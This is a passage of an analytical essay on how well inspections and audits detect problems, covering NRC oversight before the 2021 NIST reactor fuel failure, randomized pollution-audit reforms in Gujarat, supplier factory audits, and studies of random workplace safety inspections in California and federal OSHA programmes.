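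The crew therefore had to rely on a latch check. They turned the tool and compared its position with a reference. They also checked the height by seeing whether a collar on the tool sat flush with the index plate, which guides the tools from above the reactor. A collar that sits too high may mean the element is not fully seated.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Special Inquiry into the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Oversight* (2023) recounts that NIST's investigators later watched video of the refuelling and found that the crew had turned the tool in the wrong direction and judged its position against the wrong reference. The investigators thought this faulty check might even have loosened an element that was already only partly latched. The height check came out slightly high, but the crew's new tools were longer than the old ones, which seemed to explain it.

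That refuelling ended on 4 January 2021. Over the next month staff started and stopped the pumps that circulate the cooling water, and the loose element shifted. On 3 February, as the reactor rose to about half power during startup, too little water flowed past the element. Its metal cladding failed within minutes, according to NucNet's *Unplanned Events*, and part of it melted. High radiation readings in the exhaust stack triggered an automatic shutdown. Six staff had radioactive contamination on them but went home the same day. The release would have given a member of the public less than 0.5 millirem, against an annual limit of 100.

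The damage to research was greater. The fuel had exceeded the temperature limit in NIST's licence, so NIST could not restart the reactor until the NRC gave permission in March 2023.

### Eleven procedures a year

The NRC puts research and test reactors of two megawatts or more in Class I, which includes NIST's 20-megawatt reactor. Inspectors normally spend two separate weeks a year at each Class I reactor and complete eleven inspection procedures, one of which concerns transport. The Inspector General's office counted the requirements in the other ten and totaled the hours the NRC allots to them.

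| Subject of the procedure | Requirements | Hours allotted |
|---|---|---|
| Operator licences and retraining | 6 | 3 |
| Environmental monitoring | 7 | 10 |
| Experiments | 12 | 6 |
| Operations and maintenance | 8 | 8 |
| Audits and design changes | 9 | 5 |
| Written procedures | 4 | 5 |
| Fuel movement | 6 | 4 |
| Required equipment tests | 4 | 8 |
| Emergency preparedness | 9 | 12 |
| Radiation protection | 17 | 18 |
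| Total | 82 | 79 |

Inspectors may exceed these estimates, which leave out preparation and report-writing, but 79 hours is about two working weeks. From 2016 to 2020 the NRC had an average of four qualified inspectors for 30 reactors. Fuel movement received four hours of inspection a year, a third of the time NIST needs for one refuelling. An NRC official told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that this was "totally inadequate for a facility like NIST". To get through everything, the official looked at half the procedures on one visit and half on the other.

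The NRC's *Change Notice 04-004* (2004) announced a complete rewrite of the governing manual chapter to include "performance based concepts". Under the rewritten chapter, inspectors were supposed to concentrate on observing activities important to safety and to use documents mainly to confirm what they had seen.

The fuel-movement procedure issued with that rewrite was less demanding. It called watching part of a fuel movement "desirable", but if that was not possible at the time of the inspection, the inspector could instead verify where the fuel had ended up, read the records and talk to the people involved. This exception was easy to meet because the NRC chose when to inspect.

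### Visits that missed the refuelling

The NRC inspected the NIST test reactor as often as required, but it chose dates mainly to meet that requirement and did not time visits to coincide with refuelling. It had between three and seven opportunities a year to watch fuel movement.

If a reactor refuels five times a year and the inspector picks a week without regard to the refuelling schedule, that week has about a one in ten chance of including a refuelling. Ten such weeks over five years would include one refuelling on average, and would include none about 36% of the time. The actual record was similar. One of the five annual reports describes an inspector watching part of the fuel handling, after NIST had removed four spent elements. No inspector watched a latch check in the five years before the accident.

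The problem extended beyond fuel. The guidance recommended about 37 direct observations for each year's inspection at NIST, but inspectors documented an average of 14, with a low of nine in both 2017 and 2020.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General found a similar pattern at four other large (Class I) research reactors, where inspectors watched fuel movement in only one of 20 yearly inspections from 2018 to 2022. The office describes this as about 5% of fuel movements, but the true share must have been far smaller, since one of the four reactors, at the University of Missouri, moves fuel about once a week.

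One NRC staff member explained that no rule required inspectors to observe any particular percentage of fuel movements. Another described rearranging visits when a reactor could not support an inspection on the planned date, and admitted that "there's a lot of excuses, but there's no good excuses". In its later reply to the inquiry, the NRC added that plans at research reactors often change to suit experiments, which makes activities hard to observe. That explanation fits a university laboratory better than NIST, where the reactor ran around the clock and shut down routinely every five and a half weeks.

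### How the fuel items could pass

The fuel-movement procedure contains six requirements. An inspector could complete each of them honestly from the records and never come across the hazard.

1. The fuel-handling procedures must be adequate. An inspector could confirm that NIST had an approved written procedure and that recent changes had the right paperwork. Inspectors reviewed the refuelling procedure in 2018, 2019 and 2020 and reported no findings. Yet it omitted steps needed to make sure of a latch, and crews following it had to line up a mark that did not exist.
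2. Staff must move and inspect fuel according to the rules. The logs recorded the moves, but a log entry could not show which way a crew had turned the tool.
3. Radiation protection during fuel handling must meet the regulations. A crew can protect itself perfectly and leave an element unlatched.
4. Security during fuel movement must follow the site's plan. This too has no bearing on the latch.
5. NIST must identify and resolve significant problems with fuel movement. Inspectors reported reviewing the logs for 27 successive core loadings. In those logs, crews had noted partly latched elements four times and the use of a "universal tool" more than ten times. They used that tool when an element was partly latched. When investigators showed NRC officials the entries, one said they may have "missed" them, and another had not followed them up.
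6. The reactor must pass its required checks before normal operation resumes. A completed latch check looks the same on paper whether the crew did it correctly or not.

NIST's crews had recorded the warning signs, and the inspectors had the right files, so a larger sample of records would not have helped much. The inspectors needed time to read closely and enough knowledge of the work to understand what a change of tool meant. One official said that four hours allowed only a "cursory" review of the logs.

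All five annual reports nevertheless concluded that NIST maintained and followed procedures that effectively implemented the fuel-handling requirements. A reactor with perfectly reliable latches would have earned the same conclusion, so the clean reports gave almost no information about whether the latches were reliable. Other parts of the inspection may have been more informative, such as radiation protection, which received more than four times as many hours as fuel handling.

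Watching a refuelling would probably have revealed the faulty procedure. An NRC official said that the procedure "seemed reasonable as it was written", and that an inspector could discover the missing mark only by watching the job or talking to the people who did it. Advance notice of an inspection matters less here than it did at Minot, because even a crew taking extra care could not line up a tool with a missing mark.

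Inspectors who schedule visits around an activity lose some surprise, because they have to ask the operator for the dates. They also see the job done only once. An inspector at NIST would have needed to know which way the tool should turn, and a crew that made the mistake in January 2021 may have done it correctly on other days. Still, NIST had already documented the hazard. Its records showed nine unlatched elements between 1981 and 2009, and when staff checked the whole core after the accident, they found three more that were partly latched.

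### Warnings in NIST's own audits

The Defense Science Board's task force wanted outside inspectors to test a unit's self-assessment. NIST had such an assessment in its Safety Assessment Committee's annual audit of the reactor, and NRC inspectors had to determine whether NIST had implemented or resolved the committee's recommendations.

Inspectors read the audits and praised them but did not record the committee's concerns. In 2016, 2017 and 2019 they used identical wording to report that the audit "provided good insight into the licensee's program" and that NIST had responded as needed. In 2018 they called the audits beneficial.

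The NRC Office of the Inspector General read the same audits and found at least four concerns about complacency or safety culture (the priority that staff and managers give to safety) and at least six about training. In one case, the committee noticed that the shift rotation had synchronized with the reactor's cycle, so each crew kept doing the same job and might forget how to do the others. In 2019 the committee warned of complacency and recommended a regular survey of attitudes to safety. An NRC official later said it "wasn't a coincidence" that several of these concerns were among the accident's root causes.

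The NRC staff say that inspectors do review such concerns but normally leave them out of their reports unless they see an actual or potential safety problem, and can raise lesser points with managers at the end of a visit. This is partly reasonable, because an operator that expects a citation for every weakness its own auditors find may soon get less candid audits. But an inspector can ask a year later what became of the survey without discouraging candour. Inspectors were required to check how the recommendations were resolved, which even a well-written audit does not show.

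### Two smaller reactors

The Inspector General's office also examined two Class II reactors, which are below two megawatts and which the NRC inspects every two years. At Aerotest, a company in San Ramon, California, an inspector in 2005 found fuel elements so deformed that they had stuck in the core. The NRC opened a follow-up item and said it would monitor the fuel. In 2007 it closed the item, partly because Aerotest planned to buy replacement elements and free the stuck ones. The inspection report listed no findings of significance, although Aerotest's data sheets for that inspection listed 20 fuel elements as stuck and had the word "crack" beside another.

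Aerotest stopped running the reactor in 2010, and fuel inspections starting in late 2011 found 22 damaged elements. The NRC issued a violation in December 2013. The official responsible for the earlier inspections had received no training on damaged fuel, and admitted that it was a "mistake" to close the item before Aerotest had carried out its plan.

At the University of Texas at Austin, staff loaded two aluminium-clad fuel elements into a reactor licensed only for stainless-steel cladding, which tolerates higher temperatures. They ran it that way for nine months before reporting the error in November 2022. The error did not damage the fuel. NRC inspectors had not watched fuel handling there during the previous five years. They could meet the inspection requirement by reading about half of the fuel-handling logs instead.

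The NRC Office of the Inspector General suggested that the NRC might have averted the Texas violation by acting on licence amendments the university requested in 2008 and 2010. The NRC's *Response to the Office of Inspector General’s Special Inquiry* rebuts this convincingly. The requests would have changed a definition, and the university would still have needed further amendments and a technical justification before it could use the elements. This rebuttal does not affect the point about observation.

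Both reactors came to the office's attention because something had gone wrong or somebody had complained. Inspectors observed fuel being moved only once in 20 inspections of other reactors, which is better evidence of a general pattern.

### The NRC's reply and the slow revision

Veil (2024), who headed the office that runs the inspections, told the NRC's executive director in *Staff Response to the Office of the Inspector General’s Special Inquiry* that a self-assessment of the programme had found "no significant gaps". The staff reasoned that nothing was missing because existing guidance and procedures covered all the root causes of the accident.

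The inspection list already included the adequacy of the refuelling procedure, the resolution of fuel problems and the follow-up of audits. Adding a twelfth procedure would not have helped, because inspectors were completing the existing eleven from paperwork. The list's coverage is a poor reason to call the programme sound, since inspectors can cover a subject without detecting a failure in it.

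The staff's stronger argument was that oversight should be proportionate to risk. The dose from the accident was tiny, research reactors pose far less danger than power stations, and the Atomic Energy Act directs the NRC to impose on them only the minimum regulation needed to protect the public. This may well justify having few inspectors, but it does not justify scheduling their visits outside refuelling, since moving a visit to coincide with refuelling need not take many more hours.

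The staff accepted much of the criticism. They promised to put more emphasis on direct observation, asked reactor operators to tell inspectors about upcoming fuel movements, and planned new guidance on following up audits, as well as training on safety culture and the early signs of fuel damage. They set a deadline of 31 October 2024 for all of it. NIST crews now inspect the latches with a camera inside the reactor vessel.

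Rewriting the inspection procedures took longer. The target date slipped from December 2024 to September 2025 and then to June 2026, according to the staff's progress reports on the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s (NRC) Safety Inspections*, a follow-up on Class II reactors. The purpose also changed. In January 2025 the staff had identified particular documents to revise, including the procedures on fuel movement and audits. By December 2025 they were reassessing the whole programme in response to the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed the deployment of new reactors, and a presidential order to reform the NRC. They now spoke of streamlining procedures and saving time "without compromising safety". Saving time on trivial items could help if inspectors use it to watch a refuelling, but four hours for fuel movement was already too few.

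The NRC issued a single integrated procedure for all three classes of research reactor on 10 September 2026, effective 1 January 2027. The fuel-movement procedure on the NRC's current list still dates from February 2004.

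## Pollution audits in Gujarat and who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. This gave the auditors a financial reason to pass the factories, which the NRC inspectors who passed a faulty refuelling procedure at the NIST reactor did not have. The auditors often reported readings just inside the legal limit. Four economists ran one experiment to test what would happen if someone else chose and paid the auditors, and another to test whether more frequent government inspections would reduce pollution.

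### The ordinary audit market

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 industrial plants. In 1996 the state's High Court required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, to make up for the perceived failure of the board's own inspections. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe the audits in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. An auditor visited the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled its waste water and the gases from its boiler stack, and completed a standard report for the plant and the board.

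On paper, the scheme had strict safeguards. Each four-person audit team needed degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and the board had to recertify the team every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports. It could also close a plant that submitted no audit, or have its water and electricity cut off.

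But plants still hired and paid their own auditors, so they could shop for lenient ones, and auditors known for leniency could expect more work. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or roughly $200 to $300. Plants in the study that stayed in the ordinary system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples they reported.

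The board gave the reports little more than a formal review because it considered them too inaccurate for enforcement. Industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board did not follow up on them, but lost. The audits came close to the ritual inspection that Meyer and Rowan predicted, although nobody involved seems to have had much faith in them.

### Changing who chose and paid

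The experiment covered all 473 plants that were eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers placed 233 of them at random in a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the ordinary one. The reform made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
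2. They paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, enough to cover the average cost of the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. A back-check is a second, independent measurement of what an auditor has already reported. College staff arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places by the same methods.
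4. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The auditors knew that the colleges would back-check one reading in five, but not which one. The colleges had little reason to please these plants because they were licensed to audit only a different class of plant.

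### How back-checks exposed the false readings

Late in the second year, the researchers also sent back-checkers to a sample of plants in the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. The results were especially clear for suspended particulate matter, the fine particles in boiler smoke. The legal limit is 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Ordinary auditors reported 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit and only 7% above it. The back-checks found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

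The back-check readings were widely scattered, and some were far below the limit, which is evidence that auditors were inventing the figures clustered just inside it. The clustering alone would not have proved this, because plants might have cleaned up just enough to comply, or officials might have set the limit where most plants could barely meet it. In either case, the back-checks would have found the same cluster. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to report a figure just inside the limit than to measure and document a very clean stack.

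Temporary clean-ups might also explain part of the gap between audits and back-checks, but they cannot account for most of the false compliance. Auditors arranged their visits beforehand and back-checkers came unannounced, so a plant could run its pollution controls properly just for the audit. But plants in the reformed system had the same notice, and their auditors' readings were much closer to the back-checks.

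The approximate figures below are calculated from the study's estimates and cover eight air and water pollutants. They are shares of readings, not plants, because each plant had several readings.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as compliant | 85% | 67% |
| Readings that back-checks found compliant | 56% | 62% |
| Difference, or false reports of compliance | 29 points | 5 points |

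An outsider could learn more from a passing result in the reformed system. If auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation, these figures imply that ordinary auditors passed about 65% of non-compliant readings, while auditors in the reformed system passed about 14%. A compliant reading was then about 1.5 times as likely to pass as a non-compliant one in the ordinary system, and about seven times as likely in the reformed one.

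False reporting continued after the reform. Auditors in the reformed system placed 39% of particulate readings in the narrow band below the limit, while back-checks placed 14% there.

Audit firms evidently reported more accurately when the terms of the job rewarded it, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest firms. Of the 34 audit firms active in 2010, 15 worked in both systems. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked in the reformed system.

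### Lower emissions at the dirtiest plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. To isolate the effect of the audits, they left out plants that were also receiving extra government inspections. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with reformed audits. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, but the difference in air pollution was small and statistically insignificant.

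Among plants that did not send their waste water on for further treatment, back-checks found an average biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, of 191 milligrams per litre. The standard deviation was 203, and the legal limit was 30. A fall of 0.30 standard deviations would therefore be about 60 milligrams per litre, which would leave an average plant at about 130, more than four times the limit.

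The reductions in pollution came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an accurate report. When the board's own inspectors found readings up to 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. This helps explain why the share of compliant readings rose by less than three percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

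The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. A few plants in the ordinary system had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction in pollution fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had records of violations and their other samples were also well above average. The researchers tentatively estimate the reform's costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

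Better auditors also could not report on plants that avoided audits. In each year of the experiment, roughly three plants in ten submitted no report, and the share was similar in both systems. The researchers found signs that especially dirty plants in the ordinary system were among those that skipped audits.

### Why the four changes cannot be separated

Every plant in the reformed system received all the changes, so the experiment measured their combined effect but not how much each one contributed. Separating the effects would have required several groups of plants, each with a different combination of changes, and 473 plants were too few for that.

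The researchers also had reason to expect some of the changes to fail if made alone. Without back-checks, auditors could pocket a higher fee or hand part of it back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. Random assignment would do little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples.

The bonus for accuracy began a year after the rest of the reform, which offers a partial clue to its effect. Reported pollution in the reformed system fell during 2009, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary system at the start of 2010. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more candid. But the researchers did not withhold it from a randomly chosen group of auditors, so another change at the turn of the year could have contributed.

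There is weaker evidence that back-checks had an effect on their own. After a back-check at one of their plants in the ordinary system, auditors reported more accurately on their other plants in that system. They may have realised that those plants were not exempt from checking.

### Twice as many government inspections

Alongside the audit reform, the same team tested more frequent inspections as a simpler remedy for weak enforcement. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that doubled the rate of government inspection at a randomly selected group of plants. The board could not choose where the extra visits went, because they were assigned at random within that group. According to a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, the schedule guaranteed one visit in the first quarter of the year and gave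 a 66% chance of another in each later quarter.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) reported preliminary results to their funder in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*. Recently retired board staff made the extra visits, which raised the average from about two a year to four. The board cited more of these plants for violations, especially of water standards, and threatened more with closure. Yet pollution was only about 0.1 standard deviations lower than at plants without the extra visits, a difference that could have been due to chance. The 2018 paper likewise concludes that the plants increased their compliance only slightly.

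Under the programme, inspectors made twice as many inspections and cited more violations, but pollution changed little. The increase in citations was therefore a misleading measure of the programme's success.

In 2013 the researchers suggested that extra visits had little effect because several more steps separated an inspection from a penalty. By 2018 they attributed the weak result mainly to poor targeting. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on suspected heavy polluters. Half of the plants received less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The extra visits were assigned at random, without using the board's knowledge of which plants were likely to pollute most.

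The two explanations fit together. The board reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so an extra visit to a moderately dirty plant would probably produce a citation but not a penalty large enough to justify new equipment. A visit to an extreme polluter could lead to a much harsher penalty.

Duflo and colleagues estimated the value of targeting with a statistical model of how the board assigned inspections and how plants responded. In their simulations, inspections that the board assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's results because it depends on the model describing the board and the plants well. The experiment randomised the number of visits but did not compare targeted extra visits with random ones.

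More visits can therefore achieve little when inspectors go to the wrong places, but the experiment does not show that the board already knew where to send them. The researchers found that the board had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Honest audits could have supplied some of that information, but the ordinary audit market was not providing it.

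Assigning auditors at random stopped plants from choosing friendly ones, but when the other experiment assigned visits at random, the board could not use what it knew about the plants to decide where to inspect. Random visits can still be useful, as California's workplace safety inspections show, but they need to find problems that the operator has reason to fix.

### Factory audits in 66 countries

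Multinational companies rely on private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. In 2012 a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, weeks after auditors had certified that the factory met a respected labour standard. Locked emergency exits and barred windows trapped some of the victims.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, use the case to ask what influences such auditors. They studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, which one large, unnamed auditing company carried out between 2004 and 2009. The auditors used the same yes-or-no checklist, covering issues such as child labour, working hours, wages, fire safety and blocked exits. They recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

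The buyer paid for some of these audits, and the factory or its agent paid for others. Comparing audits of the same factory, Short and colleagues found that auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid, or about 5.9 instead of 6.5. That is a much smaller distortion than in Gujarat's ordinary audits. One possible reason is that the buyer nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid had less opportunity to shop for a lenient auditor. If so, letting an operator choose its auditor may do more harm than making it pay. The comparison is only suggestive, because nobody back-checked the factory audits to count the violations the auditors had missed.

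Each additional in-house course taken by a team's most highly trained member was associated with 0.14 more recorded violations, so a team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses rather than two would record about one more. The courses taught practical skills such as detecting manipulated payrolls. Graduate degrees had no detectable effect. More experienced teams recorded more violations, though each extra year added less than the last. All-male teams recorded fewer than teams that included women.

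Teams recorded 4% fewer violations when at least one member had audited the factory before, which agrees with Jin and Lee's finding about new restaurant inspectors. Gujarat's three-year limit on audit firms also addressed familiarity between auditors and plants, but rotating firms did little good while the plant chose the replacement.

Auditors also recorded fewer violations with each audit, about 0.9 fewer in a factory's second audit than in its first and about 1.3 fewer in its third than in its second. Without an outcome measure, nobody can tell whether the factories improved or only learned what the auditors would look for.

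Unannounced audits recorded only about 0.2 more violations than announced ones, a difference that could have been due to chance. Advance notice may matter less for faults that a factory cannot easily hide or fix within a few weeks, such as too few emergency exits.

Short and colleagues did not run an experiment. The auditing company told them it assigned staff mainly by language, availability and the need for a qualified lead auditor, which makes it less likely that certain teams got the worst factories. Still, the researchers could not rule out other differences between the audits and called for randomised experiments to test the results.

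### Whether the results apply elsewhere

Gujarat's audit market was unusual in that auditors sold many reports for less than an honest one cost to produce, and all sides already believed the system was unreliable. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors or to environmental regulation in other countries. A regulator elsewhere should not expect that changing how auditors are paid and assigned will cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, as it did in Gujarat.

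The same conflict of interest is much more likely to arise elsewhere than an effect of the same size. The factory audits, which covered dozens of countries, had a smaller bias in the same direction. Duflo and colleagues also cite research by Strobl and Xia on two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

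Emissions fell in Gujarat partly because the board had power over the plants and used it. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants that later submitted audits had their utilities disconnected at least once. Where a regulator never acts on bad results, honest auditing may produce accurate reports without reducing pollution. The cost of compliance also matters. *The Impact of Inspections on Air Emissions* (Hanna and Oliva, 2010) found that American plants cut air emissions by 15% on average after a Clean Air Act inspection, with larger cuts in industries where reductions were typically cheap. The study followed ordinary inspections over time and did not assign them at random, so its estimate is less secure than those from Gujarat's experiments. It does suggest that the weak response to extra visits in Gujarat does not hold everywhere.

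The remedies may be harder to apply to other fields than the diagnosis. Learning a client's books takes time, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that financial audit assignments might last longer than a year. Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered than there were places, but a young field such as the evaluation of frontier AI models may have few firms to choose from.

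Back-checks work best when a second team can repeat the measurement. Repeating a measurement at a chimney or drain takes an unannounced visit and the same equipment. A second team would find it harder to check an auditor's account of an interview, because managers could coach the staff before it arrived. The Gujarat results cover only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

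## Random workplace safety inspections in California

In California, a single random visit from a safety inspector seems to have reduced injuries for at least five years, whereas extra random inspections in Gujarat barely reduced pollution. The California study is the best evidence that an ordinary government inspection can change working conditions as well as paperwork. Later studies of federal inspections broadly support it, though the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

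### The visit and the citation

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety rules directly in 29 states. The other 21, including California, run their own agencies under plans that OSHA approves. A state's programme must be at least as effective as the federal one, so the federal procedure is a reasonable guide to what a state inspector does, although fines and other details differ.

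Johnson, Levine and Toffel describe the federal procedure in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*. The inspector arrives unannounced, explains why OSHA chose the workplace, and walks through it looking for safety and health hazards. At a closing meeting with managers, and sometimes employees, the inspector discusses any violations and the strengths and weaknesses of the employer's safety programme. Safety inspectors therefore routinely give the kind of advice that the Defense Science Board's task force wanted to keep out of nuclear inspections.

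A few weeks later, OSHA issues a citation for any violations, usually with a fine. The citation sets a deadline for correcting each hazard. Employers can appeal, and OSHA often reduces the fine for those who fix the violation immediately. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) estimates that inspecting a workplace with a high injury rate led on average to about five citations and $6,156 in penalties, in 2009 dollars.

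Many workplace hazards are visible, which gives safety inspectors an advantage over the NRC inspectors who read fuel logs at the NIST reactor. An inspector can see that a saw has no guard without checking records, and an employer who gets no notice has little time to fit one.

### Why random selection matters

From 1996 to 2006, Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, randomly picked some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

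In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) explained why ordinary comparisons can mislead. About half of US inspections follow a complaint or an accident, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others. This can make inspections look useless or even harmful. Following the same workplaces over time can instead make inspections look more effective than they are, because injury rates usually fall after an exceptionally bad year whether or not an inspector comes.

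Federal data collected by Li and Singleton suggest how large the second error could be. Workplaces above OSHA's threshold for priority inspection reported an average of 19.1 serious cases per 100 full-time workers in one year and 9.5 four years later. Only about 30% of them had received a planned inspection in between, so crediting inspectors with the whole decline would greatly exaggerate their effect.

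Levine and colleagues measured injuries using workers' compensation claims, because inspections don't change the incentives for recording those claims. Most earlier studies used the injury logs that employers must keep, but inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order employers to improve them. An inspection can therefore appear to cause injuries by making an employer record more of them. After OSHA imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few large plants for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

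The study's design was weaker than that of a clinical trial, to which Levine likened it. The researchers did not know exactly which workplaces had been in Cal/OSHA's lottery, so they could not compare those selected with those not selected. They instead matched each inspected firm with an uninspected one of similar size in the same industry and region. The Department of Labor therefore rated the causal evidence "moderate" in a review. The reviewers were still confident that inspections caused at least part of the improvement, because the two groups had similar injury rates and trends beforehand.

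### Fewer injuries and no detectable loss of jobs

The table gives the study's main estimates. The confidence intervals for injuries and their costs convert its logarithmic estimates into percentages.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of a random inspection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of injuries | −9.4% | −16% to −2% |
| Cost of injuries | −26% | −40% to −8% |
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
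| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

The evidence that inspections reduced injuries is fairly strong, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. Inspections might have prevented one injury in six or only one in fifty. The confidence interval for employment excludes all but a very small loss of jobs, whereas the one for sales includes a fall of 8%. Over the study period, 4.4% of the inspected firms and 5.6% of the others went out of business, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

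The study found evidence that the decline in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period it examined, so employers had apparently done more than tidy up for the inspection.

The firms in the study averaged 34 employees and about $25,000 a year in workers' compensation costs. A 26% reduction would save roughly $6,600 a year. A federal inspection cost OSHA about $3,400 in the 2000s, so if Cal/OSHA's costs were similar, the savings would have exceeded the cost of an inspection within the first year. This calculation excludes what employers spent on removing hazards. Levine estimated that each inspection saved employers and their insurers $98,000 to $197,000 over five years, but that estimate is much less certain because it relies on a survey in which executives guessed at the indirect costs of injuries.

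The study did not test why the inspections worked. Employers may have corrected the cited violations, learned something from the inspector, or started to take safety more seriously. They also had a reason to keep up the improvements, since injuries cost them money. A polluting factory in Gujarat, by contrast, bore little of the harm it caused.

A RAND Corporation study suggests that it matters which violations inspectors cite. California requires employers to train workers, look for hazards and investigate the causes of injuries. According to Safety+Health's *California's IIPP reduces injuries among cited employers*, injury rates fell by at least 20% in the two years after inspectors cited employers for breaking these requirements. Inspectors issued such citations in only 5% of inspections. The cited employers were not a random group, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal after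 a period of unusually high injury rates.

Even if the estimated effect is exactly right, it does not show that a workplace with a clean Cal/OSHA report is safe. The study measured what happened after inspections and did not compare the safety of firms that passed with that of firms that failed.

### A federal threshold and two federal lotteries

From 1999 to 2014, OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme sent inspectors to workplaces that had reported high injury rates. The programme ranked them mainly by the number of cases per 100 full-time workers in which an injured or ill employee missed work, had restricted duties or moved to another job. In one year, workplaces with more than 15 such cases per 100 full-time workers went on the primary inspection list.

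Li and Singleton compared workplaces just above the threshold with those just below it. A factory with a rate of 15.1 should be similar in most ways to one with a rate of 14.9, but more likely to be inspected. Crossing the threshold raised the chance of inspection by 22.7 percentage points. They estimated the effect of a single inspection by dividing the difference in later injury rates by this increase.

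They found that an inspection reduced the rate of such cases by about 1.6 to 1.8 per 100 workers, or roughly 20%, in the following calendar year. That is twice the California estimate, but the effect did not appear in later years. They also found no statistically significant effect on the total number of cases or on cases in which workers missed days of work. Their estimates were imprecise, and problems in matching workplaces to inspection records may have inflated them by up to a fifth.

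Peto, Hoesly and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration’s Site-Specific Targeting Program*, found no significant effect. They ran a randomised trial in which 2,520 workplaces received a warning letter, a letter and an inspection, or neither. They also compared workplaces on either side of the thresholds, using data from one year of the programme. The two analyses could rule out only a fall of more than about 40% in the injury rate, so they could easily have missed an effect as large as California's. Li and Singleton also found little when they restricted their data to 2007.

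The California study's researchers then examined a larger federal lottery. When one of OSHA's local offices had too few inspectors to visit every workplace on its list, software chose some at random. The charitable funder Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* gives the result for 13,251 workplaces on the lists from 2001 to 2010. Over four years, being chosen led to 3% fewer injuries that kept workers off the job, or 4% fewer at the workplaces that OSHA inspected. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The result is more credible because the researchers specified this analysis in advance and so could not pick the most flattering of several.

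The published version, by Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), reports a larger effect of 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, or 9%. The estimates probably differ mainly because OSHA later inspected many of the workplaces that had lost the lottery. Over the first four years, the share of workplaces inspected was on average only about 50 percentage points higher among winners than among losers. A 3% difference in injuries would then imply an effect of about 6% per inspection, and other differences in method presumably explain the rest of the gap. An effect between 4% and 9% seems a reasonable reading of the federal evidence, and the California estimate is at the top of that range.

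### Why the results might differ

Chance could explain much of the disagreement, since the margins of error are wide and overlap. The studies also looked at different workplaces. The California sample covered single-site firms with at least 10 employees, whereas the federal programme covered sites with at least 40 employees, many belonging to larger companies with their own safety staff. Such companies may have less to learn from an inspector. Industry may matter too, since Li and Singleton found the clearest signs of improvement in manufacturing and little sign of it in health services.

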